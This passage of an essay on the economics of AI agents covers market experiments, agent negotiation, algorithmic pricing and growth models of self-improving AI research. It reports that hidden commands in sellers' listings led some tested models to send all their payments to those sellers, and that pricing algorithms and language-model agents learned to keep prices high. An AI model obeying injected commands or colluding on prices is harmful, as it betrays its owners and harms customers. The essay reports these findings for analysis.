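But the $100 buyer and the $40 seller can agree on any price from $40 to $100, all equally efficient. At $45, the buyer gains $55 and the seller gains $5. Competition would keep the price between $60 and $80, because outside that range one of the other traders would want to trade too.

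Random traders do badly at settling on a price. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat compared repeated simulations with experiments on people. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 among random programs, 1.70 among people, and 1.74 among programs that learned from earlier offers which prices others would accept. Gjerstad and Shachat ask whether anyone would say that the price of wheat had settled if a contract sold for $624 just after the exchange opened, $371 ten minutes later and $736 after that.

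They also dispute that the market imposes the limit. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint, but an auctioneer can only stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have. The auctioneer can't stop her from overpaying for wheat, because the auctioneer doesn't know what it is worth to her. Traders have to know what the wheat is worth to them and refuse to trade at a loss, which is a modest form of rationality. This objection is convincing, and it also applies to AI agents. If a shopping agent misjudges how much its owner values a coat, the rules of the market will not prevent a bad purchase.

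Random traders also get the average price wrong when supply and demand are lopsided, as Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough*. In a simplified example, a hundred sellers can each supply a part for $50, and only ten buyers want one, at up to $100. Competing sellers would undercut one another until the price was about $50. Now suppose buyers and sellers meet in pairs, buyers bid at random between $0 and $100, sellers ask at random between $50 and $100, and they trade at whichever offer came first. The average price is $75, and it would be the same with a thousand sellers, because the sellers don't respond to competition. Cliff and Bruten gave their traders an elementary form of machine learning, which brought prices much closer to those in markets with human traders.

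Two later studies weaken the result further. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated Gode and Sunder's findings and traced them to a detail of the auction's rules that others had overlooked. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to train a program to trade among simple random strategies, and it learned to earn more than they did. A market of random traders is therefore unlikely to last, because the first trader that learns will profit at the others' expense.

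### Mistakes that copies share

Becker's shoppers obey the law of demand only as a group. A single shopper buys a random amount of bread, between 0 and 100 before the price doubles and between 0 and 50 afterward, and so buys more at the higher price one time in four. Among a million shoppers who choose independently, the high and low choices cancel out, and total sales practically never rise with the price. But if a million shopping agents are copies that all make the same random choice, the whole market behaves like a single shopper, and sales rise with the price one time in four.

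Most copies will fall between these extremes, making mistakes that are related but not identical. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the coat, that each agent typically misjudges its value by $10, too high as often as too low. The variance of the average mistake is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

where σ is the typical mistake of one agent, n is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. A ρ of 0 means that the mistakes are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 that they are identical. To derive the formula, square the sum of all the mistakes. This gives n squares, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different agents' mistakes, which average ρσ² each. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance.

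As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same. The table gives the typical size of the average mistake, which is the square root of the variance.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | $1.41 | $3.30 | $7.11 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $3.16 | $7.07 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $1.00 | $3.16 | $7.07 |

If agents' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a million agents' estimates is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. Economists seldom need to worry about this with human shoppers, except in fashions and panics. AI agents may share a model, and Hadfield and Koh add that a third party might manipulate many of them at once. Talking to one another may also make agents more alike. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which interaction reduced the diversity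 of agents' opinions and decisions.

When agents share a mistake, the people who own them can benefit. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off. Suppose a monopolist with no costs sells a subscription that is worth $10 to twenty people and $6 to ten others. It charges $10 and earns $200, since $6 would bring in only $180. If the agents of the first twenty all wrongly value the subscription at $7, the most profitable price becomes $6, and each of their owners saves $4. If only one agent had made this mistake, the price would have stayed at $10.

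Copying also lets one worker take many jobs at once. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a job market in which workers bid for tasks and acquire public reputations. They first filled it with 100 workers that acted at random, and the market still reproduced two patterns found in real economies, including high unemployment when vacancies are few. When workers could hold many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took most of the work. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 if one worker gets everything, was 0.70 when all the jobs required the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of skill. This concentration didn't require clever workers, so Hanson could add it to his models by changing how many jobs a worker can do, without describing how the worker thinks.

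### Two roads and one warning

Similar agents cause the most trouble where people do best by choosing differently from one another. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies a commute with two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes, plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on that road. If half take each road, every trip lasts an hour and nobody can save time by switching.

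Fifty agents running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini chose a road each day for 60 days. Each agent received its own recent travel times, and the researchers varied only the daily traffic message.

| Daily message | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Many changed roads together |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed close to an even split |
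| The same, with a warning that many drivers might switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96 per cent stayed on one road |

With the warning, the agents avoided the emptier road because others might go there, so almost none took it. When 47 of the 50 were on one road, their trip took 95.2 minutes, and any one of them could have cut its own trip to 26.4 minutes by switching alone. Hardly any switched, even when the researchers extended the experiment to 100 days.

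Fifty commuters who tossed coins would have averaged 60.8 minutes, which is better than the agents managed with any of the messages. Random choice works here, as in Becker's model, because independent choices balance out. If all fifty followed a single toss, every trip would take 100 minutes.

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 240 people in groups of 20, paying them more for shorter trips. Half the groups received yesterday's travel times and half received the warning, and trips averaged about 62 minutes in both conditions. People chose the road that had been less crowded 51 per cent of the time, about as often as they would by chance. But some habitually took that road and others avoided it, whereas nearly all the warned agents avoided it. This variety probably helped keep traffic balanced between the roads, though the experiment did not test that directly.

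When people and agents shared the roads, people learned to take the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. With only 5 agents among 20 commuters, both averaged about 61 minutes. An owner would therefore lose little by using the same agent as a few others, but a lot if nearly everyone used it. Owners who noticed this might choose a different agent, which would ease the congestion. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, make the general point that an agent's performance depends on which agents other people deploy. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues warn in *The Coasean Singularity?* that adopting an agent can then be sensible for each person but bad for all of them together.

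The result varies by model. The warning lengthened the average trip by only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before choosing, its warned agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes instead of 91.5. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, which reasons by default, crowded onto one road with or without the warning and averaged about 90 minutes, so neither a newer model nor more reasoning reliably solved the problem. Warning only some agents did help. When 5 of 20 were warned and the rest received travel times, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when none were warned and 95 when all were. The researchers had told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to outguess one another.

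### One model with many owners

The commuting agents received almost identical instructions. Real owners will give their agents different ones, which could make copies of the same model behave less alike. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* with negotiations over a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote instructions for a buying agent and a selling agent, and could test them before submitting them. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 to divide. Participants all had the same goal, because each earned a bonus of a thousandth of their agents' average gain.

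The agents' deals varied at least as much as those of people who bargained directly. Differences in the instructions' text explained 63 per cent of the variation, and measured traits of the writers, such as personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17 per cent. If the variation had come only from randomness in the model, the writers' traits would have explained none of it. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that gender also predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from bargaining between people. People bargaining for themselves most often split the gain evenly, according to Bronevetsky's notes on a talk by Imas in *Agentic Interactions* (2026).

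This is good evidence that sharing a model does not inevitably lead to a correlation of 1. However, the participants had reason to write a detailed strategy, while an owner who types only "buy me a winter coat" leaves far more decisions to the model.

Replacing the model made little difference to Imas and colleagues' results, but in other experiments better models got better deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold participants' real belongings in four parallel markets. Two markets used only the company's stronger model, Opus, and two mixed it with the weaker Haiku. Opus sellers earned $3.64 more on average for the same item, according to Practical Ecommerce, which adds that most online sales are at fixed prices, where haggling skill doesn't help. In Chiu and colleagues' job market, eight language models won shares of the work ranging from 3.7 to 15 per cent. The model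 with the largest share, GPT-OSS-120B, typically won jobs by bidding 55 per cent of the client's stated budget.

An agent's negotiating style affects its results, as does the model it runs on. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that warmth, dominance and planning affected how well they did, as they do for human negotiators. In the grain auction, the traders' skill hardly affected the total gain but could determine how they shared it. The same is true of haggling, except that unskilled agents may also fail to agree and lose the whole gain.

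### Agents that take the first offer

Giving agents different instructions may not remove a habit they all share. Microsoft researchers found such a habit in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want flautas, live music and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents and paid for one of the meals they proposed. A meal that met every requirement was worth about twice its usual price to the customer, and any other meal was worth nothing.

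When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible gain for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading models did worse, but still better than a customer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking for music or seating.

*Homo economicus* can't do worse with a longer list of options, since it can ignore the extra ones, but the AI agents could. When the researchers lengthened the list of search results from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Hadfield and Koh describe a related theoretical model by Liang, in which someone looking for a partner does better to meet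 two people in person than to let a slightly inaccurate AI clone search an unlimited number of other clones, provided people differ in enough ways.

Every model tested chose the first proposal it received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10 to 30 times better chance of a sale. Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal for $10, $12 and $14, and their proposals arrive in random order. A buyer that waits for all three pays $10, while one that takes the first pays $12 on average. The $14 restaurant gets a third of the sales from buyers that take the first proposal, and could get more by answering faster, so it has little reason to lower its price. An economist who assumed that buyers compare offers would wrongly expect the restaurants to compete on price rather than speed.

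A marketplace might fix this without changing the agents by collecting all proposals and showing them together, since GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a list of search results. Dishonest sellers are harder to deal with. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards or hidden commands to choose them, and the commands often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to those businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for any of these tricks. Newer versions of the tested models now exist, and the businesses in these experiments did not adapt to the agents' habits as real ones would.

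### Programs that can read each other

Some abilities of AI agents change the game they are playing. Suppose two firms' agents must each decide, once and without talking, whether to share repair data with the other firm. If both share, each firm gains $3,000, and if neither does, each gains $1,000. If only one shares, it gains nothing and the other gains $5,000. Each firm gains more if its agent withholds the data, whatever the other agent does, so two rational agents both withhold and each firm gains $1,000. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who play it only once have no way to make their cooperation depend on the other player's.

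In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs can cooperate if they can read each other's code. Each firm submits a program that shares its data if the other program is identical to itself, and withholds it otherwise. If both firms submit this program, each gains $3,000. If one firm submits anything else, the other firm's program withholds its data, and the first firm gains at most $1,000. Neither firm can therefore do better by changing its program, a situation Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

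Requiring identical programs is fragile, since a single extra space would end the cooperation. Researchers have therefore studied programs that simulate each other and respond to what they predict. If each program always simulated the other, neither would finish, because each simulation would contain another. But a program could share without running a simulation 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. The chain of simulations would then end after about 20 steps on average.

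Hanson mentioned in 2008 that AIs might be able to show others their minds, and an economist can include this in a model as an extra move. But someone who knew only the payoffs would predict that both agents withhold. Today's agents could use this ability most easily with copies of themselves, since it is simple to check that two files are identical but very hard to predict a neural network's behavior from its weights. Each firm would also need to know that the program it had read was the one the other firm was running.

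### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Cooperation between sellers is usually bad for their customers. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day if both charge a high price and $400 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $1,500 and the other earns $100. A station that undercuts for a day gains $500, but if the other then cuts its price too, both earn $400 the next day and the first station loses $600, more than it gained. Two patient, rational owners can therefore keep prices high without agreeing to. But economic theory does not predict that they will, because they can also settle on low prices or on many patterns in between.

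Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which programs settled on high prices by themselves. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that independent pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to charge more than competing sellers would. When one cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a while, then gradually raised them again. Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that agents running on language models could also keep prices high. There is also some real-market evidence, from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017.

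Algorithms may also keep prices high simply because they have learned badly. Suppose one of the stations uses a program that records how much it earns at each price. It tries the low price on three days when the other station happens to charge the low price too, and earns $400 each time. It earns $1,000 a day at the high price, so it stops trying the low one and never discovers that it could have earned $1,500. Abada and Lambin suggest that algorithms often collude because they explore too little, and that making them explore more brings prices closer to competitive levels. Dou, Goldstein and Ji find something similar in simulated financial markets, where a few unlucky results can make an algorithm permanently stop trading aggressively.

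A regulator who sees only the prices cannot tell whether a pricing program has never learned that price cuts are profitable or has correctly learned that its rival will retaliate. The remedies differ, because more exploration helps in the first case but may not help in the second.

AI agents can also push prices down. Chiu and colleagues ran their job market with winning bids either secret or public. When the bids were public, agents undercut one another, pay kept falling, and agents spent less time training. Regulators often worry that public prices will have the opposite effect by helping sellers collude. The agents played repeatedly in both this experiment and Calvano's, so repetition alone does not determine whether prices rise or fall. The outcome also depends on how the agents learn and what they can see.

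### A rule for when design matters

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) observes that some market outcomes depend on how intelligent the traders are, while others are robust. An economist can test which kind of outcome a forecast concerns by changing the agents in the model while keeping their budgets and the market's rules the same.

The first change is to replace the agents with ones that choose at random but never knowingly make a losing trade. If the forecast stays the same, as it does for total gains in many double auctions, it does not depend on the agents' intelligence. The second is to make all the agents follow the same random choice. This raises the average commute from about an hour to 100 minutes, so a traffic forecast requires an estimate of how alike the agents are. The third is to let the agents remember, retaliate and read each other's code. If that changes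 the forecast, as it does for the two petrol stations, the economist needs to know how the agents learn and what they can see of one another.

By this rule, Yudkowsky was right that an economist can go wrong by treating AIs as cheaper and more numerous people, since a million copies may provide only as much information as ten independent opinions. But Hanson's method can account for much of this, because economists can estimate how alike agents are from their choices, without examining their internals. Past choices are a less reliable guide when agents retaliate or read each other's code, because an agent may not yet have faced the move that would change its behavior.

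## Growth models with minds that differ in number, speed and ability

A million copies of one research AI may try much the same ideas, so they could discover less than a million different scientists would. Growth economists handle questions like this with an idea production function, the part of a growth model that turns research effort and existing knowledge into new technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a standard version, which in slightly simpler notation is

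dA/dt = θ × A^φ × N^λ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. N is the number of researchers, and θ is their general productivity. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if new discoveries get harder because people have already found the easy ones. The exponent λ describes how the rate of progress scales with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the rate by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

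Speed enters differently. Suppose that everything in research ran s times as fast, including thinking, experiments and deliveries of equipment. The same discoveries would arrive in the same order in 1/s of the time, so

dA/dt = s × θ × A^φ × N^λ

With λ at 0.5, having ten times as many researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 3.2, while making the researchers ten times as fast multiplies it by ten for any value of λ.

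Yudkowsky compares 10,000 researchers working for one year with 100 working for a hundred years. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0, the large group makes √10,000 = 100 units of progress in its year, while the small group makes √100 = 10 units a year, or 1,000 over the century. A hundred researchers running a hundred times as fast would make those 1,000 units in a single year. If λ is 1, the two groups make equal progress, and if it is above 1, because researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, the large group makes more progress.

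The gap between the groups also depends on φ, for which Trammell and Korinek report an estimate of about −2. At that value, every advance makes the next one harder, which narrows the gap. If the large group raises technology by 59 per cent in its year, the small group raises it by 214 per cent in its century, which is less than four times as much.

Economists cannot read λ directly from the historical record. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at λn/(1 − φ). A λ of 1 with a φ of −2 gives n/3, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a φ of −0.5, so economists who know only the two growth rates cannot tell which pair is right. The difference is large for AI, because a hundredfold increase in researchers would at first multiply the rate of progress by 100 if λ is 1 and by 10 if it is 0.5. The record also cannot show the effect of faster thinking, because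 people have never thought much faster than they do now.

### Fast minds and slow experiments

In practice, nobody can speed up everything. If researchers spend a share w of each project waiting for experiments, and their thinking becomes s times as fast, a project takes

w + (1 − w)/s

of the time it took before. The table shows how many times faster research becomes.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
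|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The millionfold speedup that physics seems to allow is therefore worth very little in a field where experiments take up half the time.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepted that some fields are like this. Astronomers already use every minute on a large telescope, so thinking twice as fast might not help them. Mathematicians, by contrast, hardly wait for anything. He thought most laboratories were limited more by thinking than by equipment, because they close at night while the researchers sleep, which would be wasteful if the instruments were the scarce resource. This evidence is clever but weaker than he wanted, because cells keep growing in an incubator after everyone has gone home, and a three-year drug trial takes three years however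 fast its designers think.

Fast researchers would spend their money on faster instruments. Yudkowsky expected this, but conceded that building instruments takes longer than rewriting software. He thought an AI might avoid the delay if it could work out how proteins fold by thought alone, since it could then order custom proteins by email and use them to build molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. Nobody has built the molecular machines, although no superintelligence has tried.

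When computing power is scarce, its owner must choose between running more minds and running them faster. Suppose that running a mind a hundred times faster takes a hundred times the computing power, and that the owner has enough for either 10,000 minds at ordinary speed or 100 fast ones. With λ at 0.5 and no experiments, the fast minds make ten times as much progress as the slow ones. But if experiments take up half of a project's time at ordinary speed and can't be sped up, each fast mind completes only about twice as many projects as a slow one, and the 10,000 slow minds make five times as much progress as the 100 fast ones. The fast minds could come out ahead again if the owner used the chips of waiting minds to run other minds. Whether number or speed matters more therefore depends on λ, how long experiments take, and whether chips can be reassigned while minds wait.

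In AI research, experiments also run on the same kind of chips as the AIs doing the research would. Suppose that progress is proportional to the square root of thinking multiplied by the computing power available for experiments. A hundred times as much thinking, with no more chips for experiments, would then make progress only ten times as fast.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Moore's Researchers, Yudkowsky's model of emulated engineers who run on the computers they design, is about speed alone. Let y be the amount of time the engineers have experienced, in units chosen so that the speed of computers is e^y. This is Moore's law, with the engineers' own time in place of the calendar. Since the engineers experience time at the speed of their computers,

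dy/dt = e^y

To solve this, divide both sides by e^y, which gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Adding up both sides over time gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Therefore e^(−y) = C − t, and

y = −ln(C − t)

The speed of computers, e^y, is 1/(C − t). If ordinary engineers double it every 18 months, one unit of time is about 26 months. Starting from human speed, the engineers run twice as fast after 13 months, four times as fast after 19 and a half, and ten times as fast after a little over 23. At 26 months the speed becomes infinite. (The version that takes three years lets the engineers speed up only when each doubling is complete.)

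In the model, computer speed becomes infinite in a finite time because faster computers increase the yearly gain in speed in two ways. Under Moore's law, that gain is proportional to the speed already reached, so φ is 1. Running the engineers on the computers multiplies the gain by the computers' speed again, which raises φ to 2. Trammell and Korinek show that economists' standard equation produces the same result for technology whenever φ is set above 1, and their worked example also uses 2.

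If the owners used better computers to run more engineers instead of faster ones, φ would rise by only λ. An explosion requires an original φ above 0 if a fixed number of engineers keep getting faster, but above 1 − λ (0.5 if λ is 0.5) if their number grows while their speed stays fixed. Yudkowsky was right that speed and number scale differently, but if φ is about −2, neither produces an explosion unless something else is growing too.

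He gave several reasons why the curve would stop. Physics limits how fast any computer can run, and an engineer who thinks quickly may still have to wait for slow robots. Engineers may also get stuck. He imagined chip designers making no progress between 2020 and 2030. If their emulations were running 64 times as fast as people by then, those ten years of work would take about eight weeks of calendar time. Growth would then resume if anything remained to discover.

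Yudkowsky did not think any of this would happen, and said it avoided the interesting part of the problem because the engineers become faster but not smarter. He wanted to show the difference between using faster computers and running on them. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years in the past or ten years in the future. He guessed that Moore's law's doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers, or to 17 with the future ones. Engineers who ran on the future computers, however, would work about a hundred times as fast.

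Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said that the simplest growth models should have a single quantity of labour, which combines how many people work, how long they work, how fast they think and how well trained they are. This is a fair criticism, but using a single quantity also requires an assumption. Multiplying number by speed before applying λ means assuming that doubling either one has the same effect.

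Yudkowsky also drew a stronger conclusion from this kind of mathematics. He expected a self-improving AI either to "flatline" or to explode, and thought that anything in between would need an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. In the equation dA/dt = gA^p, steady exponential growth does require p to be exactly 1, but a wide range of exponents produces growth that looks gradual on the timescales people plan for. If p is 1.1 and technology starts out growing at 2 per cent a year, the explosion is 500 years away. If p is 0.5 and technology starts out growing at 100 per cent a year, after ten years it is 36 times as advanced and still growing at 17 per cent a year.

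### Returns on reinvested thought

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to contribute much. He thought an AI would gain more from better algorithms and from spreading onto existing computers. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about his idea of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI's capacity to think grows when it uses that capacity to improve itself.

He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 more, a figure physicists call k, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It doubled so slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released later, as the fission products broke down. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, with the same k, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay in the returns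 mattered as much as their size. Likewise, an AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement will grow far more slowly than one that can improve its own code overnight, even if each improvement is equally large.

Yudkowsky described three possible futures, depending on k. If k is below one, AI fizzles. With a k of 0.5, an improvement of 10 units leads to another of 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy as it takes on more of the world's work. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above one and the returns come quickly, a single system races ahead. Yudkowsky expected this third outcome.

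Much of the paper is about what evidence could distinguish these futures. He thought human evolution counted against a fizzle. If better brains were becoming exponentially harder to find, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. As he admitted, a critic could answer that these are just three labels for fossils, and that nobody has measured how much more intelligent each was than the last. Evolution also works by trial and error on whole populations, so what is hard for evolution may not be hard for an engineer.

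His evidence about science is more directly relevant to growth models. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. A charitable explanation is that the remaining problems are harder. He preferred to blame human limitations, since people have to share ideas through speech, work in bureaucracies and spend decades training each new scientist. He acknowledged that the sociology of science was not his field.

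In economists' terms, the charitable explanation is about φ and the other is about λ. If discoveries are getting harder, a brilliant AI will face the same difficulty as everyone else. But if people work badly in large groups, one large mind, or copies that can exchange their thoughts directly, might avoid most of the waste. Both explanations fit the slow return on extra scientists, so Yudkowsky's observation isn't enough to tell which is right. This ambiguity does show why he and Hanson could expect such different things from the same history.

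Yudkowsky asked each side to write down its growth curves and say which historical facts ruled them out, then put the rival curves into a common model, and finally estimate how probable each was. He expected even a successful effort to answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions, and he did not offer his own equation for a self-improving AI. Economists have since written down many curves, but few describe minds more capable than people.

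### How economists model research by machines

Trammell and Korinek say they ignore differences in skill. Their model can represent the number of researchers, the amount of capital that helps or replaces them, and how productive each is. But they multiply the number of researchers by their productivity before applying λ. A researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast therefore counts as a hundred researchers, and Yudkowsky's hundred fast researchers do no better than his 10,000 ordinary ones.

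Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide research into many tasks, all of which must be done. When machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest. If machines do 90 per cent of the tasks, a team of a thousand researchers can put ten times as many people on each remaining one. But the tasks left to people soon limit the pace of research, and a single round of automation raises growth only temporarily as long as φ is below 1.

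Automation that never stops can have a lasting effect on growth. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining research tasks every year, φ is 0.5, and tasks substitute for one another fairly poorly (an elasticity of substitution of one-half). Technology then settles into growth of about 4 per cent a year. This works only if the economy can build machines fast enough to do the tasks they take over. If φ is −2, discoveries come too slowly for the economy to build enough machines. The shortage of machines then holds back research, and growth fades towards zero even though automation continues.

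When machines do all the research tasks in Aghion and colleagues' model, capital K replaces the researchers, and the equation becomes dA/dt = K × A^φ. More technology leads to more output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a Type I explosion, in which growth keeps accelerating but output is finite on any given date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date, as in Yudkowsky's toy model.

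A Type II explosion need not come soon. In the simplest case, where capital just keeps pace with technology, growth that starts at 2 per cent a year with a φ of 0.5 reaches infinity after a hundred years. A negative φ does not necessarily prevent one either. If tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas form that Hanson used, and productivity multiplies output one for one, the condition is

β / ((1 − α) × (1 − φ)) > 1

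where α is here the share of production that machines do and β the share of research. With φ at −2 and machines doing practically all the research, output explodes once they also do more than two-thirds of production. Reinvested output then adds machine researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. If some tasks are indispensable and only people can do them, there is no such explosion, and most economists regard that as the more natural assumption.

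Aghion and colleagues also try to model superintelligence directly. They give all thinking tasks a common productivity, which improves itself according to

dA/dt = A^(1 + ω)

and becomes infinite if ω is above zero. Physical tasks have a separate productivity. Suppose that output depends equally on both, with the same elasticity of one-half as before. If the two start out equal, even infinite productivity in thinking only doubles output, because somebody or something still has to move the goods. Growth explodes only if the superintelligence also finds ways to speed up physical work without limit. This model can represent a mind that is better than a human at thinking and no better at lifting, which is more than most can do. But it gives every kind of thinking the same productivity, so it cannot represent an AI that is brilliant at programming and mediocre at choosing what to program.

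### A world measured in computing power

Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) can represent such an AI. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, and that each kind requires some finite amount of computing power to match an hour of human labour. That amount can be tiny for long multiplication and enormous for comforting a patient. These amounts, all measured in the same unit, describe an AI's strengths and weaknesses.

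He answers the objection that a machine could never replace a good therapist by saying that more computing power can make up for whatever the machine lacks. He asks readers to imagine a system that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. In his model such a system is always possible, though it might be too expensive to use. The model therefore treats number, speed and ability all as computing power, and any unit of it can replace any other.

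Once machines do everything that growth depends on, Restrepo's equation for output becomes a sum in which a worker is worth exactly as much as the computing power they save. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹. By those figures, the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He also cites an estimate that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

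With machines doing the research as well, output grows at

growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and equals 1 − φ. If computing power grows by 30 per cent a year and φ is −2, output grows by 40 per cent. Restrepo concludes that AI research does not necessarily lead to an explosion, since an explosion would require computing power itself to explode. But he has assumed that computing power grows at a steady rate whatever the researchers discover. Yudkowsky's engineers spend all their time making better chips, and Restrepo's scientists have no way to do so. His result shows that computing power has to accelerate for output to explode, and says nothing about whether it will.

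Growiec divides production into hardware, which acts on the physical world, and software, which processes information and supplies the instructions. A person with a spade provides both, a tractor provides only hardware, and an AI provides only software. Hardware and software complement each other, so clever instructions are worth little if nothing can carry them out. Within software, people and machines can replace each other, and the machines' contribution is the skill of their algorithms multiplied by the computing power that runs them.

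Growiec separates better algorithms from more hardware, which matters because engineers can copy an improved algorithm onto every machine at once but have to build each new chip. Because he multiplies the two, though, an algorithm that is ten times as good has the same immediate effect on output as ten times as many chips. He can explain where greater ability comes from, but he still treats it as a larger quantity of what people already supply.

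### Whether greater ability is worth a certain number of minds

Suppose that an ordinary AI has a 90 per cent chance of solving a problem in a year and a better one has a 99 per cent chance. Two ordinary AIs working independently match the better one, because the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. On a harder problem, the ordinary AI might have a chance of one in 10,000 and the better one a chance of one in two. Matching the better one would then take about 6,900 ordinary AIs, and no number of them could match it if each had no chance of solving the problem.

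More minds therefore can't substitute for more able ones at a single rate across all kinds of work. Restrepo could allow for this by giving each kind of work its own rate, but he assumes that every rate is finite. He also measures each kind of work by what a person can produce. This leaves out work that no person can do, which is the kind Yudkowsky was mostly worried about.

The calculation also overstates what the ordinary AIs can do, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among 6,900 attempts, which a computer can do for mathematical proofs but nobody can do quickly for business strategies.

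Chess provides some evidence for both sides. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played a game against Garry Kasparov over the internet. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and a typical move drew about 5,000 votes. The group played much better than its best member could have alone, and Kasparov called it the greatest game in the history of chess. He still won, after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky used this as evidence that people combine their abilities inefficiently. He later added that Kasparov had read the other side's forum during the game, which weakens the point considerably.

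With computers, greater numbers turn into greater ability more smoothly. Each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant amount to a chess program's rating, so a weak program on enough hardware can match a strong one. Yudkowsky noted that Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power. If a doubling is worth 60 points, Deep Blue would have needed more than 300 times its own hardware to catch up, or about 1,600 times as much as Deep Rybka 3 used. This supports Restrepo's view that enough computing power can make up for a worse design, but the amount needed can be very large, even in a game with fixed rules where a program can tell at once whether it has won.

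### How much AI has sped up AI research

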